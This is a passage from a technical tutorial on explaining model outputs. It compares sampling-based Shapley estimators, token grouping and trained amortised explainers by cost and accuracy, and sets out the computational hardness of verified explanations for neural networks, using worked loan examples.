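Results like the second run's are fairly common with ten subsets per word, because the standard error of each score is about 0.15, nearly as large as the gap between the words. The wrong word comes out ahead in 13 per cent of runs, and the top word differs between two runs about one time in five. With 100 subsets per word, the wrong word comes out ahead in fewer than 1 run in 500. Each test needs one pass with the word and one without it, so on the example model the small run takes 3.2 seconds and the larger one takes 32 seconds.

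Separating words with closer scores takes far more samples. If the true scores were 0.51 and 0.49, the gap would be a tenth as wide, and separating the words equally well would take about a hundred times as many passes. A simple way to check which differences are real is to run the method twice and compare the rankings. Fixing the random seed makes the two runs agree but doesn't make either more accurate.

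### Estimators that need fewer passes

The square-root law holds for any one way of drawing samples, but some ways start with a smaller error. A widely used trick is *paired sampling*, which runs every subset $S$ together with its complement $S^c$, the set of features that $S$ leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this helps. They split $f$ into two parts,

$$f_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{f(S) - f(S^c)}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{f(S) + f(S^c)}{2},$$

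and show that only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Whatever the even part adds when feature $i$ joins a subset $S$, it takes away again when $i$ joins the other features outside $S$, and the Shapley formula gives both cases the same weight. Running both members of a pair lets the regression cancel the even part, which would otherwise be noise. In their tests with 10,000 passes, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset, although they point out that pairing has no guaranteed advantage, because it leaves fewer independent samples.

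Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws every subset size equally often. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with an older method that adds features in random orders. With about 100 passes per feature, Leverage SHAP's squared error was 3 to 16 times lower. By the square-root law, the older method would need 3 to 16 times as many passes to match that error. The comparison did not include the original KernelSHAP.

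Fumagalli and colleagues go further with their own estimator, OddSHAP, which fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find which combinations of features matter, then runs a regression on the odd terms only. With 10,000 passes, its reported squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But most of the models in this test were themselves made of decision trees. Only two were neural networks, a text classifier with 14 tokens and an image classifier with 16 patches, and at about 100 passes per feature their errors were only 1.7 and 2.7 times lower. OddSHAP also needs at least ten passes per feature before it uses its regression, which takes 13 minutes for 1,000 tokens.

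Some published reductions in computation were measured on problems small enough to solve exactly. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports an error of 0.010 with 512 model calls on synthetic problems with 10 features, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so twice as many calls would eliminate the error.

SPEX deals with a different shortcoming, which better sampling of single-feature scores cannot fix. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Scoring words one by one gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, and misses that they are positive only together. Such joint effects are called *interactions*. SPEX writes the output as a sum with one term for every possible combination $T$ of features,

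$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T),$$

where $F(T)$ measures the importance of the combination. There are $2^M$ terms, but for real language models nearly all of them seem to be close to zero, and most of the large ones involve fewer than five features. SPEX exploits this *sparsity*. It chooses which words to hide according to an error-correcting code, a scheme that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, and then decodes the outputs to find the few large terms. With the settings in the paper, the number of passes is roughly

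$$K \approx 3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 M.$$

SPEX can handle about 1,000 features because $K$ grows only with the logarithm of $M$, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than single-feature scores did. For the example prompt, though, the formula gives about 38,000 passes, or 51 minutes. SPEX can also fail if a model's output depends on very many combinations.

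Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also found that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80 per cent of the next-smaller combinations were also among the most important terms. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore hides random sets of words, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and reads the important combinations off the trees. It needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. Because fitting the trees also takes time, it was only about 3 times faster on a small text classifier and 5 times faster on a larger image-and-text model. On a model of 8 billion parameters, the forward passes take up more of the total time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

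In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduce ProxySHAP, which improves on ProxySPEX with a faster way of computing interactions from the trees and an optional correction for the trees' errors. ProxySHAP had lower errors than the main alternatives across 54 datasets. The correction relies on plain sampling. With $M$ features and $K$ passes through the model, the bound on its variance grows like $M^{k-1}/K$ for combinations of up to $k$ features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when $K$ is much larger than $M^{k-1}$. For pairs among 1,000 tokens, the second condition requires far more than 1,000 passes. In a test on an image-and-text model, the correction made the computation about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

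It is hard to say how well these savings carry over to long prompts, because measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values. Thies and colleagues ran through all subsets only for problems with up to 25 features. Most of their larger problems with known answers involve models with special structure, such as trees. For long texts, researchers instead test how well an explanation predicts the output when they hide random words, which is useful but doesn't measure the error in the Shapley values.

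### When to group tokens into sentences

If the 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, treating each sentence as one feature cuts $M$ by a factor of 20. At 100 passes per feature, the total falls from 100,000 passes to 5,000, and the time from 2.2 hours to 6.7 minutes. This saves more than most of the better estimators do, and it can be combined with them. ProxySPEX uses between $2M\log_2 M$ and $8M\log_2 M$ passes. For 1,000 tokens, that is at least about 20,000 passes, or 27 minutes. For 50 sentences, it is about 560 to 2,260 passes, or 45 seconds to 3 minutes, plus the time for fitting the trees. KernelSHAP's default falls only from 4,048 passes to 2,148, because its formula has a large fixed term, so users have to lower the number themselves to save more.

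Grouping is the better way to reduce computation when people want to know which passage the answer came from. Kang and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Among 128 sentences, the three-way combination that SPEX ranked most important contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Removing whole sentences also keeps a prompt readable, unlike removing half its words.

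Sentences are too coarse a unit when the output depends on a single word, such as a "not" in a contract clause. A program can then work in stages. Suppose the prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. The program removes each paragraph in turn, then each sentence of the two most important paragraphs, then each token of the two most important sentences. Including the original prompt, this takes $1 + 10 + 10 + 40 = 61$ passes, instead of 1,001, and 5 seconds. The shortcut fails if two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so the program never tests their sentences.

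Grouping also changes the scores. If we merge the credit record and the guarantor in the loan example into a single feature, "security", approval requires both income and security, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Income's value was 2/3 before the merge, although the model is the same. Anyone who compares attributions between prompts should therefore divide all the prompts in the same way.

### Which method for which limit

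On the example model with one GPU, the choices look like this:

| Time available | Method | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Gradient for every token | 0.24 seconds | Features whose effect has levelled off |
| 1 second | Occlusion of 10 paragraphs | 0.9 seconds | Repeated information, and detail within a paragraph |
| 10 seconds | Occlusion of 50 sentences | 4.1 seconds | Repeated information |
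| 10 seconds | Exact Shapley values for 6 blocks | 5.1 seconds | Detail within a block |
| 10 seconds | Integrated gradients, 40 steps | 9.6 seconds | Effects that depend on the choice of baseline |
| 10 minutes | ProxySPEX on 50 sentences | 45 seconds to 3 minutes, plus tree fitting | Combinations whose parts do not matter separately |
| 10 minutes | Leverage SHAP on 50 sentences, 5,000 passes | 6.7 minutes | Which features act together |
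| Overnight | Leverage SHAP on every token, 100,000 passes | 2.2 hours | Which features act together |

For a user at a screen, occlusion of paragraphs or sentences is usually the best choice, because it shows how the answer changes when a passage is removed, which a layperson can understand. Gradients are better when the user needs a score for every token within a second, or when the prompt is long and has no natural divisions. If thousands of users will ask for explanations of the same model, a trained explainer may require less computation overall than any of these methods.

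More computation does not always make an explanation more faithful. When Butler and colleagues fitted a plain linear model to a network's outputs on inputs with some words hidden, its predictions stopped improving after a certain number of passes, because a linear model can't represent interactions. They also found that SHAP scores on these long inputs predicted the outputs worse than a constant guess at the average. This does not make the scores wrong, because Shapley values divide up the credit for one output and aren't meant to predict others. But users who read them as a forecast of the effect of deleting several words can be badly misled, even if the scores are exact. More sampling can't make that forecast reliable, and exact Shapley values are intractable for neural networks in general.

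An attribution that is quick to compute is also quick to test. Removing the five top-ranked sentences and rerunning the model takes one forward pass. If the answer is still just as likely, the method has missed something, perhaps a fact that the prompt contains twice. A second pass with only those five sentences shows whether they are enough to produce the answer. The two tests together take at most 0.16 seconds, so even a one-second explanation can include them.

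## Training a fast explainer in advance

Every method in the previous section starts from scratch for each prompt, even when two prompts are almost identical. *Amortisation* moves most of the computation into a single training run, which produces an amortised explainer. Each new explanation then takes one pass through the explainer, however many features the input has. If the explainer is as large as the example model, that pass takes 0.08 seconds.

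Training an explainer is difficult because nobody has a collection of exact Shapley values for long inputs for it to learn from. Methods for training explainers differ mainly in what they use instead.

### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer to predict Shapley values without a single true value in its training data. They started from the regression behind KernelSHAP. If $f_x(S)$ is the model's output when only the features $S$ of input $x$ are present, the Shapley values of $x$ are the solution of

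$$\phi(x) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(f_x(S) - f_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in U}\phi_i = f_x(U) - f_x(\emptyset).$$

The average is over random subsets $S$ of the features, drawn with probability proportional to KernelSHAP's weights $w(S)$. So the scores of any group of features should add up as closely as possible to that group's effect on the output, and the scores of all the features must add up exactly to their combined effect.

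KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for every input. FastSHAP replaces the unknown numbers $\phi_i$ with the outputs $g_i(x;\theta)$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, and minimises the average over all training inputs:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(f_x(S) - f_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S} g_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

For a classifier, the loss also averages over the possible classes, and the explainer learns one set of scores for each class.

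This loss contains only the model's outputs on partly hidden inputs, which take one pass each. Suppose the explainer currently gives our loan applicant scores of 0.5 for income, 0.2 for the credit record and 0.15 for the guarantor, and the random subset is income and credit record. Those two features raise the output from 0 to 1, but their scores add to 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared gap of 0.09. The true Shapley values also leave a gap, since 2/3 for income and 1/6 for the credit record add to 5/6. But they have the smallest average squared gap over all subsets, so the explainer moves towards them over many steps. Because the explainer uses the same parameters for all applicants, passes run for one applicant also improve the scores of similar ones.

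The sum constraint needs separate treatment, because nothing in the network forces its outputs to add up correctly. FastSHAP spreads the missing amount evenly over the features:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \frac{1}{M}\Big(f_x(U) - f_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{j} g_j\Big).$$

In the loan example the three scores add up to 0.85 instead of 1, so each one rises by 0.05. The total squared error falls from 0.029 to 0.022, although the scores for the credit record and the guarantor move further from their true values. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the total error. On a census dataset, explainers trained with it had less than half the error of those trained without it. Jethani and colleagues also tried penalizing wrong totals in the loss, which made the results slightly worse. For images they dropped the requirement that the scores add up to the correct total.

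FastSHAP usually needs a third network because most models can't take an input with missing features, and averaging over background examples would multiply the number of passes. Jethani and colleagues therefore first train a *surrogate*, a copy of the model, to reproduce the original's outputs when part of the input is hidden. The surrogate needs only one pass for each such input, but its errors carry over to the explainer.

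### The results in 2021

On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could compare the scores with near-exact Shapley values. With 12 to 96 features per input, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass of its explainer. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500 runs. The researchers summarise this as a speed-up of at least 600 times over the original KernelSHAP and 200 times over the best alternative. With more runs, the sampling methods could become more accurate than FastSHAP, whose accuracy is fixed once its explainer is trained.

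The researchers could not compute true Shapley values for images, which they divided into 196 patches, so they tested how quickly a classifier's accuracy fell when they hid the top-ranked patches and how quickly it recovered when they showed only those. FastSHAP did best on the first test, but on the second it did worse than a version of KernelSHAP that used the surrogate. KernelSHAP ran with its default settings, about 2,400 passes for 196 features, so FastSHAP was compared with a rather noisy estimate.

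On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took seven and a half hours. But training FastSHAP took eleven and a half hours.

### Learning from expensive or noisy explanations

A more direct approach is to run a slow method on many inputs and train a network, the explainer, to imitate the results. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller did this for four text classifiers in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021). Each explainer was a copy of the classifier with a new output layer that gave one score per token. Two learned to imitate integrated gradients and two learned to imitate sampled Shapley values.

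One motive for training a fast explainer in advance is to reduce energy use. Training a classifier on 100,000 texts for ten rounds takes two million passes, counting forward and backward passes separately. Estimating Shapley values by sampling takes 10,240 passes for a 512-token text, so explaining about 195 such texts takes as many passes as training the classifier.

For a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, explaining about 10,000 test pairs took 48 hours with the slow method and about two minutes with the trained explainer. This comparison overstates the explainer's advantage, because the slow method processed the texts one at a time while the explainer ran in batches. The gain also depends on which method the explainer imitates. For film reviews, integrated gradients with six steps came closer than the explainer did to the 20-step explanations it was trained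 to imitate, so using fewer steps would have saved much of the computation without any training.

Preparing the training data for the sentence-pair explainer, just under 100,000 explanations, took over 600 GPU-hours. Given the slow method's speed, the explainer would save computation overall only after producing roughly 125,000 further explanations. Any explainer trained on full-quality explanations must produce at least as many as it was trained on before it saves computation overall.

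Cheaper training data solves most of this problem. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train on quick, noisy estimates of the scores. Let $\tilde\phi(x)$ be such an estimate. If it is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x;\theta) - \tilde\phi(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\|^2 + \text{noise},$$

and the noise term doesn't depend on the explainer. The parameters that best fit the noisy scores are therefore the ones that best fit the true scores. Noise slows training down, while bias teaches the explainer the wrong function. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with a biased Shapley estimator, which produced poor explainers.

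In their image experiments, also with 196 patches, the explainer was much more accurate than the estimates it had learned from. Its error matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. They also compared the two approaches at equal total computation, including the explainer's training. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, and the explainer learned from estimates that used 2,257. The explainer had the lower error for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. It worked less well for LIME, whose scores vary in scale from one input to the next. Covert and colleagues also warn that a team can't easily predict how much computation the training estimates will need for a given accuracy.

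Zhang and colleagues show that FastSHAP and this method both fit a network to estimated Shapley values and differ only in how they measure the distance between the network's outputs and the estimates. Covert and colleagues found that the two methods were similarly accurate with the same total computation, so the simpler one is usually the better choice.

### Cheaper training and other kinds of score

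Training time matters most when the model changes often. Napolitano and Cagliero (2026), in *LightningSHAP*, remove the separate surrogate and train a single network whose scores, added up over the visible features, must also reproduce the model's output on the partly hidden input. On medium and large tabular datasets, they report 25 to 60 per cent less total time (training plus explaining) than FastSHAP. On a census dataset, training time fell from 1,723 to 911 seconds. On the two smallest datasets, which had fewer than 900 training examples each, training took about 50 per cent longer than FastSHAP's.

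LightningSHAP was also more accurate than FastSHAP on all ten tabular datasets, but neither was nearly as accurate as a good sampling method. On the census data, the average distance from the exact values was 0.087 for FastSHAP, 0.048 for LightningSHAP and 0.004 for a method that adds features in random orders. With a dozen features, a user who can wait a few seconds gets much more accurate scores from sampling.

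*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024; presented at IJCAI 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good outputs. The explainer outputs a probability of keeping each feature. The program draws random selections of features from these probabilities, runs the model on each selection, and computes a reward equal to the model's output divided by the number of features kept. Training makes selections with high rewards more likely, and the final probabilities serve as scores. These scores favour small sets of features that keep the output high, so they are not Shapley values and need not add up to any particular value.

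Pan and colleagues' explainer took 7 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 260 to 313 seconds for methods that query the model 100 times per image. Training it on 1.3 million images took about 5 hours on one GPU. When trained on only 50,000 images, it did better than FastSHAP when the top-ranked patches were hidden first and worse when the lowest-ranked ones were. Pan and colleagues mistakenly state that FastSHAP needs SHAP scores as training labels. Its loss contains no such scores, though the criticism applies to Empirical Explainers.

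### When training pays for itself

If training takes the equivalent of $C$ forward passes and each explanation then saves $s$ passes, amortisation reduces total computation after

$$n^* = \frac{C}{s}$$

explanations. The result depends heavily on which method the explainer replaces. The running times that Jethani and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show how heavily. Besides KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, they timed GradCAM, a gradient method for image networks that takes a single forward and backward pass.

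| Method that FastSHAP replaces | Time per image | Images before training pays off |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 27 seconds | 1,500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.055 seconds | 800,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.023 seconds | 2 million |

Suppose a team wants Shapley values for the example model on prompts of 50 sentences. It collects 10,000 typical prompts and computes a noisy estimate for each with 500 passes, for a total of 5 million. Training an explainer of the same size for ten rounds, at three passes per prompt per round, adds 300,000. The 5.3 million passes take 118 GPU-hours and cost \$236 at \$2 per hour. The trained explainer then needs one pass per explanation, compared with KernelSHAP's default of 2,148, so it saves as many passes as the team spent on it after about 2,500 explanations.

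The 10,000 prompts and 500 passes are assumptions, because the experiments described above used much smaller networks. An explainer for free text also has to read the model's answer along with the prompt, since it can't learn a separate set of scores for every possible answer. Running the explainer takes another 16 gigabytes of memory. Training it takes far more, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU with ordinary methods, so a smaller explainer may be more practical. Pan and colleagues found that an explainer's architecture made little difference to its accuracy as long as the explainer was large enough.

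A company that explains all of its 10 million prompts a day would reach 2,500 explanations in about 20 seconds. Training would pay off in under an hour and a half even if the alternative were occluding ten paragraphs, which takes only 11 passes. It would never pay off for an auditor who needs only 300 explanations, which KernelSHAP would finish in 14 hours for about \$29.

Model updates can make the fast explainer more expensive than the slow method, because the team has to train a new explainer after each update. Training saves money only if the team needs more than $n^*$ explanations between updates. Suppose a bank explains 1,500 decisions a month. If the model stays the same all year, one training run replaces 18,000 slow explanations and costs \$236 instead of about \$1,700. If the bank updates the model every month, the twelve training runs cost about \$2,800, so the slow method is cheaper.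 Starting from the previous explainer would help only a little, because nearly all the computation goes into new estimates from the updated model.

Some models change even faster. Napolitano and Cagliero simulated a system that detects network intrusions and retrained both the detector and its explainer every day. LightningSHAP's total time was up to 70 per cent lower than FastSHAP's. With millions of network connections to explain, daily training can still be worthwhile.

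A time limit can justify training an explainer even when doing so saves no computation. KernelSHAP takes almost three minutes for the 50-sentence prompt, which is too slow for a user waiting at a screen.

### Errors that look like good explanations

Unlike a sampling method, a trained explainer gives the same scores every time for the same input, so running it twice doesn't reveal its errors. Its scores also look just as tidy when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

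Schwarzenberg and colleagues give two examples of a trained explainer disagreeing with the slow method. In a film review that the classifier called positive, integrated gradients gave the word "tormented" almost no weight, but the explainer gave it a strongly negative score. In a pair of contradictory sentences, the slow method gave "running" a positive score and the explainer gave it a negative one. They speculate that the explainers had learned general rules and applied them where they did not hold. For instance, a verb that appears in both sentences may usually be a sign that they agree. They tested their explainers only on texts of the same kind as the training texts, where such errors should be least common.

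Checking the total does not expose these errors either, because FastSHAP's correction makes the total right even when the individual scores are wrong. The size of the correction is still worth recording. If the uncorrected total is off by $\delta$, the Euclidean distance between the uncorrected scores and the true ones is at least $|\delta|/\sqrt{M}$. A large $\delta$ therefore indicates an input that the explainer handles badly, but a small $\delta$ does not show that the scores are accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

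An explainer also becomes outdated when the model changes. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model so that a guarantor no longer counts. The old explainer continues to give guarantors a positive score, so customers may look for one unnecessarily. The correction would still adjust these old scores to the new model's total. To prevent this, the software can store the model's version with the explainer and block the explainer from running if the current model has a different version. The explainer can also become less accurate without a change to the model if users start sending different kinds of input.

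### Checking a sample and refining the answer

To measure these errors, a service can recompute some explanations with a slow method. Covert and colleagues judged their explainers against KernelSHAP with a million samples per image. A live service could run a smaller check each week, using Leverage SHAP on 100 random prompts with 5,000 passes each. It would record the average squared gap between the fast and slow scores, and how often both methods rank the same sentence first. On the example model, this takes 11 hours and costs about \$22.

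Part of the gap between the explainer and the slow method comes from noise in the slow method. To estimate that part, the team can split the 5,000 passes into two independent runs of 2,500 and use their average as the reference. If the runs are unbiased, the noise in the average is a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. Subtracting this noise from the mean squared gap leaves the explainer's own error. If that error grows from week to week, the explainer needs retraining.

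A random sample shows how good the explainer is on average but can miss rare failures. If one explanation in 20 is badly wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one bad explanation. If only one in 1,000 is badly wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent. It makes sense to check some unusual inputs as well, such as very long prompts and those with a large $\delta$.

For users at a screen, the service can show the explainer's scores after 0.08 seconds and start a sampling method in the background. As sampling results come in, it updates the displayed scores to a weighted average of the explainer's scores and the sampling estimates. If the explainer's typical error is $e$, the sampling error so far is $v$, and the two errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to $1/e^2$ and $1/v^2$. The weekly check provides an estimate of $e$.

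Suppose $e$ is 0.05 and the sampling error after 125 passes, or ten seconds, is 0.1. The explainer's scores then get 80 per cent of the weight. After 2,000 passes, or 160 seconds, the sampling error has fallen to 0.025 and the sampled scores get 80 per cent instead. The background run therefore hardly improves the scores in the first ten seconds, but it can serve as a check on the explainer. If the two sets of scores differ by much more than expected from $e$ and $v$, the explainer has probably failed on this input, and the service should drop its scores and tell the user that a better explanation is on the way. The papers discussed here tested fast explainers and sampling separately, so it is unknown how well the combination works in practice.

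Even with these checks, a fast explainer is accurate only on average, and its explanation of a particular case may be wrong. Schwarzenberg and colleagues recommend theirs for uses where an occasional error does little harm, such as a search engine that shows which words of a query mattered. They advise against it in critical cases where an explanation must have guaranteed properties.

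## When the explanation must be guaranteed

A guaranteed explanation has to hold for every altered input. If a bank tells an applicant that a steady income and a guarantor are enough for a loan, whatever else changes, one refused applicant who has both would prove the bank wrong. The methods described so far cannot rule out such an exception, because they only run the network on a sample of altered inputs or predict what such a sample would show. When a guarantee is required, the user can no longer choose the number of forward passes, because the amount of computation depends on how hard the network is to analyse.

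### Definitions and an example by hand

In this section $f(x)$ is the network's verdict on an input $x$, such as "approve", and not a score. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all others from $z$. The set $S$ is a sufficient reason for the verdict on $x$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } z.$$

The smallest change is the smallest number of features in which $x$ differs from an input with another verdict:

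$$\min_{y}\; |\{i : y_i \neq x_i\}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(y) \neq f(x).$$

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the network's prediction, so any change that reverses the prediction must alter at least one feature in each sufficient reason.

Suppose the bank approves loans as before (income, plus a clean record or a guarantor) and now also approves anyone who offers a house as security. An applicant has all four features. We can find a sufficient reason by starting with all four fixed and trying to release them one at a time. A feature stays released if no combination of values for the released features leads to a refusal.

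| Feature to release | Still fixed | Worst case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Income, record, guarantor | No house: approved | Release |
| Income | Record, guarantor | No house or income: refused | Keep |
| Credit record | Income, guarantor | No house, bad record: approved | Release |
| Guarantor | Income | No house, bad record, no guarantor: refused | Keep |

The resulting set is income and guarantor. It is *minimal*, since releasing either feature would allow a refusal, but it isn't the smallest sufficient reason, because the house alone is enough. If the procedure had tried releasing income first, it would have released everything except the house. The smallest change that would lead to a refusal for this applicant is losing both the house and the income.

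The procedure makes only one check per feature, but each check covers every combination of values for the released features. The last check here covers eight combinations, and with 300 released features it would cover $2^{300}$. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because it also requires searching over sets of features.

### Why exact answers are hard for neural networks

Barceló and colleagues compared multilayer perceptrons with decision trees and linear classifiers. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. *coNP* is the counterpart of NP in which a "no", rather than a "yes", comes with evidence that one can check quickly, such as an applicant who breaks the rule.

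| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set fix the verdict? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs get this verdict? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the exact Shapley values? | P | #P-complete | #P-hard |

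The Shapley results for trees and linear classifiers are from the comparison in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the features are independent. A linear classifier is a perceptron without hidden layers, so its hardness result also applies to the last column.

Linear classifiers are easy to explain because each feature always has the same effect. Suppose a loan applicant gets 3 points for income, 2 for a clean record and 2 for a guarantor, and needs 4 for approval. If the applicant has all three, a program can rank the features by points and add them in order until the total reaches 4. Income alone guarantees only 3 points, but income and record guarantee 5, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. The program can use the same ranking to find the smallest change that reverses the decision. Removing income leaves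 4 points, which is still enough, but removing income and record leaves only 2, so two features must change.

In a decision tree, a program can find the smallest change that would reverse the verdict by checking each leaf with the opposite verdict. It counts how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach that leaf, then takes the lowest count. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it must rule out all of those leaves at once by fixing as few answers as possible. This is a covering problem, and covering problems are typically NP-hard.

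A multilayer perceptron can imitate any logical circuit. Its neurons compute $\text{relu}(a) = \max(0, a)$, and with yes/no inputs $\text{relu}(1 - a)$ means "not $a$" and $\text{relu}(a + b - 1)$ means "$a$ and $b$". The original loan rule, without the house, needs just two neurons:

$$\text{approve} = \text{relu}\big(\text{income} - \text{relu}(1 - \text{record} - \text{guarantor})\big).$$

Barceló and colleagues use a puzzle called vertex cover to prove that finding the smallest input change that alters a network's output is NP-hard. In one version of the puzzle, a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, using as few guards as possible. A network can take the list of guarded junctions as input and output 1 if every corridor has a guard. If the input starts with no guards, the smallest change that turns the output to 1 gives the smallest possible team. Finding that team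 is NP-hard, so finding the smallest change must be too.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because their sum depends on how many inputs are approved. If we handle a missing feature by averaging the verdict over its possible values, the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average verdict over all inputs. The bank with the house rule approves 11 of the 16 possible applicants, so the scores of the applicant above add up to $1 - 11/16 = 5/16$. Anyone who could compute Shapley values quickly could therefore count the approved applicants quickly.

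Finding the smallest set of features remains hard even if the set only has to fix the verdict with high probability when the other features take random values. The exact problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search for the set with a counting problem for every candidate. Even approximating the smallest set's size to within any useful factor is NP-hard. Sampling can estimate the probability for a given set, but it doesn't help find the smallest one.

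### Simpler models and global questions

Combining two models that are easy to explain can produce one that is hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues' ensemble study found that every kind of explanation in the table is intractable even for two linear models that vote together. One linear rule can require a total of at least 100 points and the other a total of at most 100. Satisfying both means finding inputs that total exactly 100, which is a classic NP-hard problem. A few decision trees are easier to explain because a program can check every combination of their leaves. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations. Hundreds of trees have too many to check, and making the trees smaller doesn't make the problem tractable.

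Additive models pass each feature through its own function and add up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found that the difficulty of explaining these models depends on what values the features can take. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a program can tabulate every function, read off its lowest and highest results, and find smallest sufficient reasons and smallest changes in polynomial time. If the features are continuous and each function is a neural network, finding the lowest and highest results is itself hard. It is easy if the functions are *splines*, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomials.

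The same study shows that a model's score can be easier to explain than the verdict based on it. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value for the score is its term minus that term's average. For many additive models, computing this takes polynomial time, while computing Shapley values for the verdict is #P-complete, because the threshold makes each feature's effect depend on all the others. A bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining how each feature changed the credit score.

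Global questions aren't always harder than local ones, but some are. A feature is redundant if changing it doesn't alter the model's decision on any input. For additive models with short lists of values, checking this is coNP-complete, whereas checking a sufficient reason for one applicant is in P. The global check must determine whether any applicant is close enough to the threshold for the feature to matter.

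For neural networks, finding the smallest set of features that determines the verdict for everyone can be easier than finding the smallest set for a single applicant. If several features can each be changed without altering anyone's verdict, they can all be changed together, because changing them one after another never alters a verdict. So $M$ separate checks are enough to find the set for everyone. This shortcut fails for a single applicant. Under the original loan rule, an applicant with all three features keeps the same verdict after losing either the clean record or the guarantor, but not after losing both, so an explainer has to search through combinations.

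### How a verifier proves a claim

A *verifier* is a program that either proves no input in a given region changes the network's prediction or finds one that does. Most verified explainers repeat the procedure from the worked example and call a verifier for each check. For images, they usually guarantee the prediction only when each released pixel changes by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, because nearly any picture becomes unrecognisable if most of its pixels can take any value.

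The two-neuron loan network shows how such a proof works. To test whether income and guarantor are sufficient, the verifier sets both to 1 and lets the record range from 0 to 1. The inner neuron receives $1 - \text{record} - 1$, which is never positive, so it outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. This single calculation with ranges covers every possible record. If only income is fixed, the inner neuron's output can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the network's. The verifier then tries extreme inputs and finds that an applicant with neither a clean record nor a guarantor is refused.

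In larger networks the ranges are often too loose to prove a true claim. The verifier then picks a neuron that could be on (positive) or off (zero) and treats the two cases separately, which gives tighter ranges in each. This is called *branch and bound*. With 20 undecided neurons there can be about a million cases, and with 100 about $10^{30}$. In practice most cases end early, but nobody can predict how many will.

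### What current tools manage

VeriX, a verified explainer for image classifiers, makes one verification query per input feature. Its successor VeriX+ tests groups of features together and splits a group only if the test fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compares both strategies, run with the same verifier, to the paper's own tool, FaVeX. The times below are averages per image. The first two networks classify traffic signs, and the other two the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

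| ReLU neurons | Parameters | One feature at a time (VeriX) | Groups (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31,000 | 8.6 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 100 | 157,000 | 11 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 25,000 | 218,000 | 21 minutes | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 1.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 hours |

FaVeX switches between groups and single features, and starts each search for an exception from the near miss that the previous search found. This makes it more than ten times faster than VeriX's strategy on the small networks, but saves only 5 per cent of the time on the largest. On that network, testing groups is slower than testing single features, because the explanations contain so many pixels that most groups fail and have to be split. The averages for the two larger networks cover only ten and three images.

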